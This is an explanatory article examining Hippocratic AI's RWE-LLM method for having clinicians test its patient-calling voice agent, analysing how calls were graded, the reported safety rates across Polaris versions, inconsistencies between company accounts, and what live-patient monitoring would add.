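# RWE-LLM: Hippocratic AI's clinician evaluation of its patient-calling AI

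## What is RWE-LLM, and why was it made?

RWE-LLM, short for Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare, is a method for testing whether an AI system that talks to patients by telephone gives safe advice. The US company Hippocratic AI devised it for its own voice program, which runs on large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots. The company's chief medical officer, Meenesh Bhimani, and colleagues described the method in a March 2025 preprint of the same name on medRxiv, a server for medical manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed.

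According to the preprint, 265 physicians and 5,969 nurses evaluated more than 307,000 test calls with the program. All 6,234 held US licenses, and their experience averaged 11.5 years. The company hired the clinicians to talk with the program, and no patients took part. Over four successive versions, the share of calls with correct advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%.

### The company and its care agent

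Hippocratic AI was founded in 2023 and sells voice agents to health systems, insurers and drug companies. It justifies them by pointing to the shortage of nurses. *Polaris*, the company's first technical paper (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), cites a government estimate that the US must fill over 200,000 nursing positions every year until 2031, and proposes that software handle the phone calls that need no diagnosis. Safety testing was part of the business plan from early on. When the company raised $53 million in March 2024, it announced that its product was entering "phase three safety testing", a phrase that echoes drug trials, and that the new money would help pay for the testing (Hippocratic AI, 2024).

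The preprint calls the product a care agent. The agent checks how patients are doing after a hospital stay, asks whether they are taking their medicines, explains how to prepare for a procedure, passes on lab results and confirms appointments. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, a page for prospective customers, rules out diagnosis and prescribing, along with hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. When a call needs a person, the agent is supposed to transfer it to a human nurse.

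A non-diagnostic agent could still hurt a patient by making a mistake about medication. Two examples come from Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 paper. A patient with stage 3b kidney disease who asks about a painkiller needs to be warned against common anti-inflammatories such as Advil and Motrin. Someone on the diuretic Lasix may be prescribed 40 mg twice a day but remember it as 80 mg once a day.

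To address this danger, the company built Polaris, a system in which several models check one another. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a main language model composes the reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Specialist models support the main model with narrow jobs, such as comparing the dose a patient mentions with the prescription, or retrieving earlier lab results. For example, a patient on the diabetes drug dulaglutide might report a hemoglobin A1c (a measure of blood sugar) of 5 and ask whether that is normal. The lab and medication models together supply the normal range, the patient's previous value of 6.5 and the fact that dulaglutide lowers A1c, and the main model uses this information to write an answer.

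The main model has to wait for some specialists. Others run in the background, and their findings reach the main model only at a later turn. This keeps the conversation quick, but a background check may catch a wrong statement only after the patient has heard it. Mukherjee and colleagues list further drawbacks of the design: a specialist can raise a false alarm, and two specialists can give the main model conflicting tasks.

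The preprint covers a forerunner it calls "pre-Polaris" and Polaris 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Polaris 3.0 had 22 models, according to Hippocratic AI's launch announcement, *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*. By August 2026, the company's home page, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, was advertising Polaris 6.0, with 30 specialists around the main model.

A hospital can therefore learn little from the main model's exam score about what the whole system will say over a bad phone line, and the argument for RWE-LLM starts from this limitation.

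### The argument for testing outputs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. MedQA, one of the best known in medicine, uses multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The preprint argues that such tests have "very limited output coverage", meaning that they sample only a small fraction of what a system might say. In an open conversation, each reply depends on everything before it, and the other person may mumble, change the subject or answer a question that nobody asked. The preprint therefore argues that developers should have the finished system hold many conversations in many situations, and have clinicians judge what it says. It calls this output testing and credits red teaming, the practice of paying people to make a system fail, as an inspiration.

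*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a company technical report, argues that many apparent reasoning errors are really hearing errors, such as a misheard medicine, a swapped digit in a vital sign, or a background voice mistaken for the patient's. The model may then reason correctly from the wrong facts. A written exam cannot expose these errors because it gives the model accurate text instead of speech.

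Testing requires many calls because small tests usually miss rare errors. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice in one call out of 10,000. A test of 500 calls would miss the fault about 95% of the time, since 0.9999 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.95. A tester would need about 30,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million live calls would contain around a hundred such errors. These figures assume that test calls resemble live ones closely enough to trigger the same faults, which no number of calls can guarantee.

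The argument is sound so far, but the preprint is less clear about what it opposes. Sometimes it argues against benchmarking and sometimes against "input validation", which roughly means trusting a system because its training data were good. Benchmarks test outputs, as RWE-LLM does, but only short answers to fixed questions. Good training data plainly cannot guarantee good advice, and it is hard to say who thinks it can. Mukherjee and colleagues call this belief widespread in their 2026 report but name nobody who holds it. The disagreement over benchmarks is more interesting, and the licensing exam is not the strongest benchmark to compare RWE-LLM with.

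### What newer benchmarks add

Many researchers outside the company share its low opinion of exam scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, an article published by Stanford's AI institute (HAI) a few weeks before the preprint, compares relying on them to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules. Another HAI article discusses a review of 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare, of which only 5% used data from real patients.

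The first of these articles introduces MedHELM, a framework whose designers tried to fix the problem by building a better benchmark. They sorted the work of medical staff into five categories: clinical decisions, note-writing, communication with patients, research and administration. These divide into 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, and clinicians checked the scheme. The care agent's work falls under patient communication and administration, so the criticism of narrow coverage applies much less to MedHELM than to a licensing exam.

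Other benchmarks test safety directly. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes two: HealthBench, which uses realistic, safety-critical healthcare scenarios, and MedSafetyBench, which tests how models handle contradictions and unsafe advice.

None of this refutes the company's objection. Mukherjee and colleagues discuss many of the medical datasets now in use and point out that a typical item is still a fixed document with one reference answer. The model never has to ask a follow-up question, cope with a misunderstanding or notice that the caller has switched to Spanish. That is a serious gap in testing a telephone agent, and hundreds of thousands of spoken calls fill a good part of it.

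The practical advantage of a benchmark is that anyone with access to a model can run it cheaply and compare the score with other models' scores. Hospitals choosing between two vendors need a test that both vendors' models have taken. The preprint calls RWE-LLM "resource-intensive", and an outsider who doubted the result could hardly hire 6,234 clinicians to repeat it.

A third way to evaluate a medical conversation system is to try it on patients under human supervision. Google Research did this with AMIE, a conversational system built for diagnosis. The researchers placed it in a real clinical workflow and reported that no conversation required a safety stop. Clinical evaluators then graded the chats. Their grading seems to conflict with Hippocratic AI's statement to customers, in *Built For Trust*, that it is the only company whose language models undergo output testing by clinicians.

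### Is the assurance "significantly stronger"?

The preprint concludes that output testing gives "significantly stronger safety assurance" than the input validation "used by horizontal LLMs" (general-purpose models). Supporting this comparison requires results from both methods. One test would be to put the same version of the care agent through a benchmark suite and through clinician test calls, then see which better predicted errors in service. Another would be to have the same clinicians call a rival system with excellent benchmark scores and count the dangerous mistakes that the benchmarks had missed.

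The preprint's headline results contain neither. They follow four versions of one product, all evaluated with the same method. The rise from about 80% to 99.38% is evidence that the product improved by the company's own measure, and clinicians' error reports very probably helped. But the product also gained new models and new specialists over the same period, so the rise doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the testing, let alone that another method would have done worse.

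In the 2024 paper, Hippocratic AI's specialist models beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on healthcare tasks. The 2026 report compares Polaris 4 with the later GPT-4o. These results rank systems but don't show which way of testing a system deserves more trust.

The contrast with horizontal models is also less clear than it sounds. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (2026), a later company study, discloses that the conversational model in Polaris 3.0, the best-scoring version in the preprint, was fine-tuned from Llama 3 405B, a general-purpose model from Meta. Hippocratic AI also added specialist models around it. If anything, this strengthens the case for testing the finished product, since Meta's evaluations could not have covered the fine-tuning or the specialist models.

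### The four stages

The framework has four stages. In the pre-implementation stage, before the agent serves patients, licensed clinicians can find its faults without anyone being harmed.

In tiered review, the company's own nurses first look at the calls that clinicians have flagged for possible errors. Physicians decide the cases the nurses cannot settle.

In the resolution stage, the company's developers use the confirmed errors to correct the system. The next version then goes back to the clinicians.

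Continuous monitoring extends the search for errors beyond a single round of tests. In the company blog post *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, which has nearly the same title as the preprint, Bhimani (2025) presents this feedback loop as a route to "auto-pilot" operation and says over 95% of patient calls already run that way.

In their 2026 report, Mukherjee and colleagues expand the method with retrospective reviews of transcripts and incident reports, and with automated raters, which are language models that learn from clinicians' judgments and then score every call. They also change what the abbreviation stands for, to "Real-World Evidence LLM". This matters a little because "real-world evidence" in medicine normally means evidence from the care of actual patients, but the 2025 results came from test calls.

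### Standing and interests

The preprint was posted in the same month that Polaris 3.0 launched, and the launch announcement promoted the two together. On April 4, 2025, Bhimani invited blog readers to read the "Full Published Paper" and linked to the first medRxiv version. A hospital executive will probably take that phrase to mean that independent reviewers have approved the work. Posting on medRxiv involves no such review, so the linked version was published only in the loose sense that it was on a public server.

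A year later, in its April 2026 report, the company still cited that first version rather than a journal article. The report cites it for 306,965 interactions and 6,527 clinicians, but that version gives 307,038 and 6,234. The report also counts more nurses and fewer physicians, and its safety rates differ. The dataset has evidently been revised, but the cited version still has the old numbers. Other papers also cite the preprint, including *Large Language Models in Healthcare and Medical Applications*, a 2025 review.

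The abstract has no statement on competing interests or funding, which is normal for an abstract. Bhimani is a co-founder of Hippocratic AI, and Contrary Research's *Hippocratic AI*, an investor's profile of the company, also counts the preprint authors Miller and Vishal Parikh among the founders. The peer-reviewed study of call memory in *JMIR Formative Research*, which shares several authors with the preprint, discloses that Hippocratic AI funded it. In that study, Miller, Markel Sanz Ausin, Mariska Raglow-Defranco and Michelle Voisard declared that they were employees and might hold stock, and Agnew, an adjunct professor at the University of British Columbia, declared payment from the company for the work.

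Company authorship is common in medical research and does not make a result false, but Hippocratic AI also built the agent, hired the clinicians who called it, and employed the nurses who first reviewed the flagged calls.

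## How were the calls made, reviewed and graded?

A clinician paid by Hippocratic AI pretended to be the patient in every call of the 2025 study. The company has not always described the calls this way, and the difference affects how to interpret every rate it reports.

### Test calls or patient calls?

When Hippocratic AI launched Polaris 3.0 in March 2025, it counted the 307,038 "test calls", for which it had hired the clinicians, separately from the 1.85 million calls that earlier versions had made to patients. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 report, where they call the testing "clinician simulation".

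The exception is Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research*, a web page that lists the company's studies. Its summary of the preprint describes 6,234 clinicians reviewing "more than 307,000 real patient calls". This is almost certainly a mistake, because the numbers match those for the test calls and the page seems hastily edited. The entry for another study still contains an internal note about errors on the website. But a hospital executive who read only this page would believe that clinicians had checked the agent's work on more than 307,000 calls with real patients.

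The abbreviation RWE makes it easier to confuse test calls with patient calls. The launch announcement uses "Real World Evaluation" for the test framework and "Real World Evidence" for the 1.85 million patient calls. In the 2026 report, "Real World Evidence" became part of the framework's name. That report also seems to mix the two kinds of call in one table, which lists Polaris 3.0 with 99.38% correct advice, its result on test calls, next to Polaris 4.0 with 99.90%, which the text attributes to "all connected calls".

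One advantage of test calls over live calls is that the clinician knows the case and has the training to recognize a wrong answer, which most patients lack. But nobody acts on the advice given in a test call, so nobody can observe its effects.

### What the clinicians did

Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the procedure for an early round of testing with more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians. The company checked the testers' licenses, told them to expect calls from an AI system still under development, and obtained their consent. Each tester received a set of cases, each with a patient's background and a scenario for the call. Testers were told to play the patient accurately but to add details and complications from their experience with real patients.

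The researchers excluded testers whose first conversations lasted fewer than twenty turns, or about four minutes. This left about 3,475 conversations. Excluding people who rushed makes sense, but the rule could also remove testers who gave up early because the agent was doing badly.

Afterwards the testers filled in a survey about the agent's bedside manner, teaching and safety. They could also flag a call as containing an error, and the company's clinical team reviewed every flagged call.

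The 2025 study was much larger, averaging about 49 calls per clinician. The 2024 procedure is a guide to how those calls worked, though some details may have changed.

### From a flag to a grade

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the three tiers of review in more detail in their 2026 report. After a tester flags a call, specially trained in-house nurses decide whether the concern is clinically valid and how serious the error is. Physicians in emergency medicine or primary care settle the complex cases.

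The five severity categories are correct advice, incorrect advice without harm, and incorrect advice with the potential for minor harm, severe harm or death. The harm is always hypothetical, because the calls involved no real patients and the 2024 survey asked about advice that "may result in" harm. A severe-harm rate of 0.10% therefore means that in one call out of a thousand, someone judged that the advice could have severely harmed a patient who followed it.

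Hippocratic AI tells prospective customers that clinicians score "every response", but the preprint reports its rates per call. This is stricter, because if the agent speaks forty times in a call and makes one mistake, the whole call counts as incorrect.

An invented example shows how the tiers work together. A nurse plays a patient with back pain who takes 1,000 mg of acetaminophen three times a day. The patient mentions also taking a new cold medicine four times a day, with 650 mg of acetaminophen in each dose. The total is 5,600 mg a day, which is above the usual maximum of 4,000 mg and enough to risk liver damage. The care agent replies that the two medicines are fine to take together.

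The tester flags the call for the mistake. An in-house nurse agrees that the advice was wrong but is unsure how to grade it. This combination would probably do a healthy adult little harm over two days but could damage the liver badly over two weeks, and the nurse can't tell from the case file how long the cold lasts or how much the patient drinks. The nurse refers the case to a primary care physician, who decides that severe harm is possible. The results list the call under that category, and the developers have an error to fix.

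Another physician might have imagined a healthier patient and chosen "minor harm", so it would help to know how often reviewers agree. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the 2026 description of the tiers gives a measure of agreement. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI tool for clinicians in Kenya, a second reviewer graded a random 10% of the cases without seeing the first reviewer's scores.

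It is also uncertain whose grades went into the results. In the 2024 survey, nurses answered that "nothing incorrect" had occurred in 96.94% of cases and physicians in 96.20%. Giving the nurses' answers a weight of 80% and the physicians' 20% produces the preprint's correct-advice rate for Polaris 1.0:

0.8 × 96.94% + 0.2 × 96.20% = 96.79%

The same weights reproduce the preprint's rates for minor harm (1.32%) and severe harm (0.06%). Three matches to the second decimal are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Polaris 1.0 results were probably the testers' own survey answers, which no reviewer had confirmed or overruled. If the later results came from the tiered review instead, some of the improvement between versions could reflect the change in grading, since in-house nurses can dismiss a tester's complaint.

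### Errors that nobody flags

The tester in the example could have missed the remark about acetaminophen while thinking about what the patient should say next. The call would then apparently have counted as correct, because the preprint's abstract and the 2026 report describe tiered review only for flagged calls. Reviewing only flagged calls can remove false alarms, but it can't catch errors the tester missed.

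For Polaris 3.0, 99.38% of calls counted as correct and 0.62% as having an error. If reviewers judged every flag correctly, the true error rate would be 0.62% divided by the share of errors that testers noticed. It would be 1.24% if testers noticed half the errors and 2.48% if they noticed a quarter.

*s* may be fairly high, because the testers were experienced clinicians paid to look for faults. But they had to play a role while listening for mistakes, and a slightly wrong dose is easy to miss by ear, especially after dozens of calls.

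Checking a random sample of unflagged calls would show roughly how many errors the flags miss. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a public chatbot in Germany. An automated screen rated 1,803 of 2,035 conversations as good. Clinicians reread 100 of these and found clinically critical errors in four. If that proportion holds for all 1,803, the screen missed about 72 such conversations (95% confidence interval roughly 29 to 177). Experts who reviewed the flagged conversations had confirmed critical errors in only five.

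The same sampling method would be practical for Hippocratic AI, although the 4% figure doesn't carry over because its testers were clinicians rather than software. If the testers of Polaris 3.0 missed as many faulty calls as they caught, a check of 3,000 unflagged calls, about 1% of the number in the whole study, should turn up around 19 faulty ones.

### Who the reviewers worked for

The in-house nurses probably influenced the results more than anyone else on the company's payroll, because they could reject a flag or choose a milder grade before any physician saw the case. Mukherjee and colleagues call the physicians' decisions "independent", but in describing the tiers they don't say who paid the physicians, or whether "independent" means independent of the company or only of the nurses.

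*RN/NP Clinical Quality Reviewer*, a Hippocratic AI job advertisement on the website of its investor General Catalyst, gives some idea of the work. The nurse looks for safety concerns and inappropriate recommendations, and also rewrites the agent's responses, gives feedback to the product team and helps develop test scenarios. Reviewers meet in calibration sessions to keep their standards consistent. The job may differ from that of the nurses who reviewed the 2025 calls. If it is similar, the reviewers were grading a product they were also helping to improve. Calibration would make their grades more consistent, but could make them all lenient in the same way.

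Payment did not necessarily make anyone lenient. A company about to let its agent talk to patients has good reason to want dangerous errors found. The severe-harm rate in the preprint also rose from Polaris 1.0 to 2.0, an unflattering result that a reviewer trying to please the company could have avoided.

Still, outside judges would have made the results more convincing. Lange and colleagues had a similar conflict of interest, since they included the chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that commissioned it. But they let only clinicians with no commercial, financial or governance ties to either party decide which errors were critical.

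### Advice the agent never gave

In a slightly different version of the invented call, the patient mentions the cold medicine, and the agent expresses sympathy about the cold and moves on to the next question. A tester could honestly report that the agent gave no incorrect advice, yet the patient would go on taking 5,600 mg of acetaminophen a day.

The severity scale records how bad an error is but not its type, so the published rates don't show how many omissions the testers caught. The 2024 survey suggests that they didn't flag some of them. Mukherjee and colleagues report that nurses gave the agent a score of 89.86%, and physicians 92.25%, on whether it had covered all critical items for the call. Both scores are several points lower than the shares who found nothing incorrect, so apparently some testers considered a call incomplete without considering its advice wrong. Human nurses scored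 lower on the same question, at 86.04%, so this weakness is hardly unique to the agent.

In other medical AI systems, omissions are often the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested language models on 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variants. A panel of physicians rated how much good or harm each possible action would do, so the researchers could penalize a model for leaving out an important action as well as for recommending a harmful one. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

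*IatroBench* (2026) also scores harm by omission separately from harmful advice. Across six models, the lowest average score for omission was 0.79, while the highest for harmful advice was 0.61. These scores deserve some caution because a language model, Claude Opus, assigned them and was also one of the models tested.

The care agent has a narrower job than a system that recommends treatment, so its proportion of omissions may be quite different. But some of its most important duties are actions it must not omit, such as handing an urgent call to a nurse. In the study by Lange and colleagues, the chatbot failed to start its emergency response when a user expressed suicidal thoughts.

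Other researchers have sorted errors by type. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for AI-written replies to patients at Stanford. It has 59 error codes in five domains, including clinical reasoning, privacy and communication. There are codes for messages that are too short and for misunderstanding the patient's question, for example. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors in AI summaries of medical consultations by type and separately assesses their harm. Recording both helps developers see what to repair and hospitals judge how concerned to be.

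Hippocratic AI may already have the data for such a breakdown. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, its test calls produce detailed feedback on medication safety, symptom clarification, escalation and other subjects. The five severity rates combine all these subjects.

Even with error codes, reviewers would miss some omissions, because they would still have to notice that something was missing. Wu and colleagues make this easier by specifying the important actions for each case. Hippocratic AI could do the same in the case files it gives testers. The file for the acetaminophen call would list a warning about the combined dose as required, and the tester would only have to record whether the agent gave it.

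## What safety rates were reported, and do the figures hold up?

With Polaris 3.0, about six test calls in every 1,000 counted as containing wrong advice. With pre-Polaris, the forerunner, it was about 200. The preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives these rates:

| Version | Correct advice | Potential minor harm | Potential severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
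| Pre-Polaris | about 80% | – | – |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The rows add up to less than 100% because the table leaves out errors that could not cause harm. Subtracting the rows' total from 100% gives the share of calls with these errors, which was 1.83% for Polaris 1.0, 1.02% for 2.0 and 0.55% for 3.0.

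The rate of potential severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% before it fell to zero. Polaris 2.0 made fewer mistakes than its predecessor, but a larger share of them were dangerous, roughly one in 12 compared with one in 50.

This rise may be chance. The Polaris 1.0 rates match the survey answers in the 2024 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, and the number of calls can be inferred from the percentages. The physicians' answers fit 685 conversations: 659 with nothing incorrect, 15 with a harmless error, 10 with potential minor harm and one with potential severe harm. The nurses' answers fit about 2,810 conversations, also with one case of potential severe harm. The 0.06% therefore probably represents two calls out of about 3,500. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.21%, so Polaris 2.0 may have been no worse. For the same reason, the 0.06% is weak evidence that Polaris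 1.0 was safe.

### Two accounts of one study

The 2026 report by Mukherjee and colleagues gives different safety rates and counts from the preprint. The report's text also doesn't match its table for the final version.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 307,038 | 306,965 |
| Clinicians | 6,234 | 6,527 |
| Polaris 1.0, correct advice | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Polaris 1.0, potential minor harm | 1.32% | 1.83% |
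| Polaris 1.0, potential severe harm | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Polaris 1.0, risk of death | – | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0, correct advice | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| Final version, correct advice | 99.38% | 99.38% in the table, 99.58% in the text |

The text of the 2026 report also gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a rate might be off through chance. An interval gets narrower as the number of calls grows, so its width can be used to estimate that number. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent calls, the interval extends a distance *h* on either side, and

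n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

For the final version, *p* is 99.58% and the interval runs from 99.53% to 99.63%, so *h* is 0.05%:

n = 1.96² × 0.9958 × 0.0042 / 0.0005² ≈ 64,000 calls

The company rounded the ends of the interval, so the number could be anywhere from about 53,000 to 79,000. The calculation also assumes a standard method. Hippocratic AI uses a similar one, the Wilson interval, for another of its benchmarks, and with this many calls the two give almost the same result.

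The same formula suggests about 13,000 calls for the "early iterations", whose rate of potential minor harm was 1.89% (1.67% to 2.14%). These early rates are close to the Polaris 1.0 row in the report's table.

This probably explains the conflict over Polaris 1.0. The preprint's rates seem to come from the survey of about 3,500 conversations, and the 2026 rates from a set nearly four times as large. Chance alone can't explain the difference, because at a severe-harm rate of 0.32% the survey should have had about 11 severe cases, but it had only two. The larger set may have included harder cases, or its reviewers may have graded more strictly.

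The larger set of calls is a likelier explanation than a copying error. A copying error is possible because the preprint's rates for harmless errors (1.83%) and severe errors (0.06%) reappear in the 2026 table one category higher, as the rates for minor harm and risk of death. But the report's text gives similar rates for the early version (1.89%, 0.33% and 0.05%), each with its own interval.

If the 2026 rates are right, Polaris 1.0 was considerably less safe than the preprint suggested. By those rates, it gave wrong advice in about one call in 15, compared with one in 31 in the preprint. In about seven of the 13,000 calls, the advice could have killed a patient who followed it, while the 2024 survey found no such calls. The 2026 table also shows severe harm falling steadily, from 0.32% to 0.10% to zero, without the rise seen in the earlier figures.

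The two rates reported for the final version are harder to reconcile. Potential minor harm hardly differs (0.07% and 0.08%), so nearly all of the gap comes from harmless errors, which drop from 0.55% to 0.34%. In 64,000 calls, the two overall rates would mean about 400 and 270 faulty calls. The 2026 total is 73 calls smaller than the preprint's, but removing 73 faulty Polaris 3.0 calls would have raised the rate only to 99.49%. Perhaps reviewers regraded some calls, or the two rates cover different sets of calls. The extra 293 clinicians are also unexplained.

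Until the company explains the change, 99.38% is the better figure to use because it is the more conservative of the two and still appears in the 2026 table.

### What zero severe errors can show

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the fall to 0.00% as "complete elimination of severe harm risk". No finite number of calls could show that. If severe errors occur at a true rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three:

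3 / 64,000 ≈ 0.000047, or 47 per million calls

Polaris 3.0 could therefore make a severe error in about one of every 21,000 calls and still have a 5% chance of completing the test with no severe errors. This upper limit is low, but it depends on several assumptions.

The calculation assumes there were no severe errors. The company's claim to have eliminated them supports this, but a rate of 0.00% could also be rounded down from as many as three cases in 64,000, which would raise the ceiling to about 121 per million. The calculation also assumes testers noticed every severe error. If they noticed only half, the ceiling would double from 47 to 94 per million.

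The most doubtful assumption is that the calls are independent. Clinicians made about 49 calls each on average, and one clinician's calls share an accent, habits in playing a patient and perhaps similar cases, so later calls add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for repeated callers by dividing the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of calls per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's calls are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* were only 0.02, with 49 calls per clinician, the divisor would be 1.96. The 64,000 calls would then be equivalent to about 33,000 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise to about 92 per million. The 0.02 is illustrative, and no further correction is needed if the company already widened its intervals to allow for repeated callers.

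Different clinicians can also test similar cases. If a hundred testers play the same patient with kidney disease, the agent may handle every call correctly, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a patient with liver disease. The number of different cases therefore matters as well as the number of calls.

### What caused the improvement?

In the blog post *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani credits the framework with enabling the rise in accuracy. But the study had no control group, such as a version that developers improved without the clinicians' error reports. The product also changed a great deal between versions.

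Pre-Polaris's name suggests that it came before the system of specialist models. Hippocratic AI's web page *Polaris 2.0* describes that release as three times as large as the first Polaris system, with six times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) in its main model.

For Polaris 3.0, Hippocratic AI added "deep thinking" models that triple-check labs, medications and escalations. The company gives these models significant credit for removing rare errors. New speech software cut the error rate for transcribing medicines and numbers from 4.2% to 0.5%. The developers also used lessons from 1.85 million patient calls, separate from the hired clinicians' feedback.

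The 2026 report comes closest to a controlled comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Polaris 4's main model alone with the full system, which includes specialist models. The main model alone had an error rate of 3.1% on medications and 7.4% on escalation, while the full system's rates were 0.01% and 0.07%. The system's design can evidently reduce errors a hundredfold.

Clinicians' judgments of the test calls helped train the specialist models that check the agent's work, so some of the benefit of testing reached patients through those models. The rates for successive versions can't be used to separate the effect of testing from the effect of the specialist models.

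The two accounts also differ on when the system improved most. By the preprint's rates, the first Polaris cut errors by 84% and Polaris 2.0 cut the remaining errors by 61%. By the 2026 rates, the cuts were 66% and 82%, so the larger proportional gain came with Polaris 2.0, which introduced a much bigger main model.

The callers and cases may also have changed. Easier cases would have raised Polaris 3.0's score even if the agent had not improved. Reusing the same cases would avoid this problem, but fixing the errors the agent made on them would then probably raise its score, even if it did no better on new cases.

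The later tests may have been harder. According to Hippocratic AI, the average call grew from 5.5 to 9.5 minutes with the new features of Polaris 3.0. If test calls also grew longer, the agent had more time to make a mistake in each one, and the per-call rates understate its progress.

Easier cases or more lenient grading probably can't fully explain a fall in errors from about 20% to under 1%, so the agent almost certainly improved. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from RWE-LLM.

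### The human baseline

The safety table in the 2026 report lists these results for "Human Clinicians": 81.16% correct advice, 14.72% harmless errors, 4.12% potential minor harm and no severe harm. Taken at face value, these figures mean that clinicians gave wrong advice in almost one call in five, about 30 times as often as Polaris 3.0.

The company has promoted this comparison heavily. In *Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025) calls the system "Clinically Safer Than Average Human Clinician Doing the Same Tasks". Hippocratic AI's home page still has a chart showing human clinicians beside Polaris 1.0 to 6.0.

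The figures for human nurses are identical to those in the 2024 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues. They randomly chose 60 of the nurses who were testing Polaris to play patients in additional calls with a separate team of human nurses, who had the same patient backgrounds and call objectives as the AI. Afterwards the 60 testers filled in the same survey.

The "human clinicians" were therefore nurses, and other nurses played their patients. No physicians rated the human nurses in the 2024 survey, although a footnote in the 2026 report attributes the assessment to both physicians and nurses. The confusion may come from the company's Polaris 2.0 page, which presents a physician-judged comparison with nurses.

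The comparison has strengths as a test of Polaris 1.0. Nurses rated the AI and the humans using the same questions. They found nothing incorrect in 96.94% of the AI's calls, compared with 81.16% of the humans' calls.

The 2024 paper also contains a plausible reason for the gap. In separate skill tests, human nurses scored 46% on recognizing over-the-counter medicines that a patient's condition ruled out, and 58% on recognizing excessive doses. Polaris scored 89% and 82% with the help of physician-approved reference tables. A nurse at work could look up the medicine or ask a pharmacist, so the scores may reflect memory more than the advice a patient would eventually get.

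The survey is an unreliable measure of human accuracy. Testers chose what the advice "may result in" from several outcomes, including "nothing incorrect" and "no harm". A tester who thought the advice was fine could reasonably have chosen "no harm", which the company counts as an error. The same wording applied to the AI's calls, where few testers chose that answer, so it can't easily explain the whole gap between the nurses and the AI. But the testers seem to have been hard to please, since the human nurses scored only 87.34% on whether they were as effective as a nurse.

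Comparing these nurses with later versions of Polaris is less fair. The nurses' results are the testers' own answers from 2024, so every complaint counted, while tiered review may have removed some complaints about Polaris 3.0. The cases may also have differed.

The human baseline is weakest on severe harm, where the nurses had a rate of 0.00% and Polaris 1.0 had 0.06%. If each of the 60 testers made two or three calls to human nurses, matching the survey's average number of AI calls per nurse, there were only about 150 such calls. By the rule of three, finding no severe harm in 150 calls is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%, far above any severe-harm rate the company has reported for Polaris.

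## Does it show that the system is safe with real patients?

A test call ends when the clinician hangs up, but after a live call the patient may misunderstand the advice, ignore it, or follow it and get worse. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes evaluating voice systems at each step, from whether the system hears a critical word correctly to whether the patient can act on the answer. The framework is untested, but it includes steps after the call that RWE-LLM cannot observe.

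After deployment, clinicians need to review a random sample of live calls, whether or not anyone complained. Someone also has to find out what happened to the patients, by phoning them or checking hospital records. Patients and staff need a way to report incidents, because even a large sample can miss a rare but serious harm. Outsiders need enough access to check the company's conclusions.

### How a clinic network monitored its AI

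Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has done much of this for a different kind of tool. Its AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to warn clinicians of possible mistakes while they write up a visit. The tool never talks to patients, so Penda's results can't show whether Polaris is safe, but a company with a voice agent could use the same methods.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Penda also phoned patients eight days later, but only about 39% responded. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other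 group, a difference that could be due to chance.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but at that early stage clinicians couldn't reliably see them. Grading the tool's advice would not have exposed this problem, because the advice was right. Penda also discovered only in live use that the tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once.

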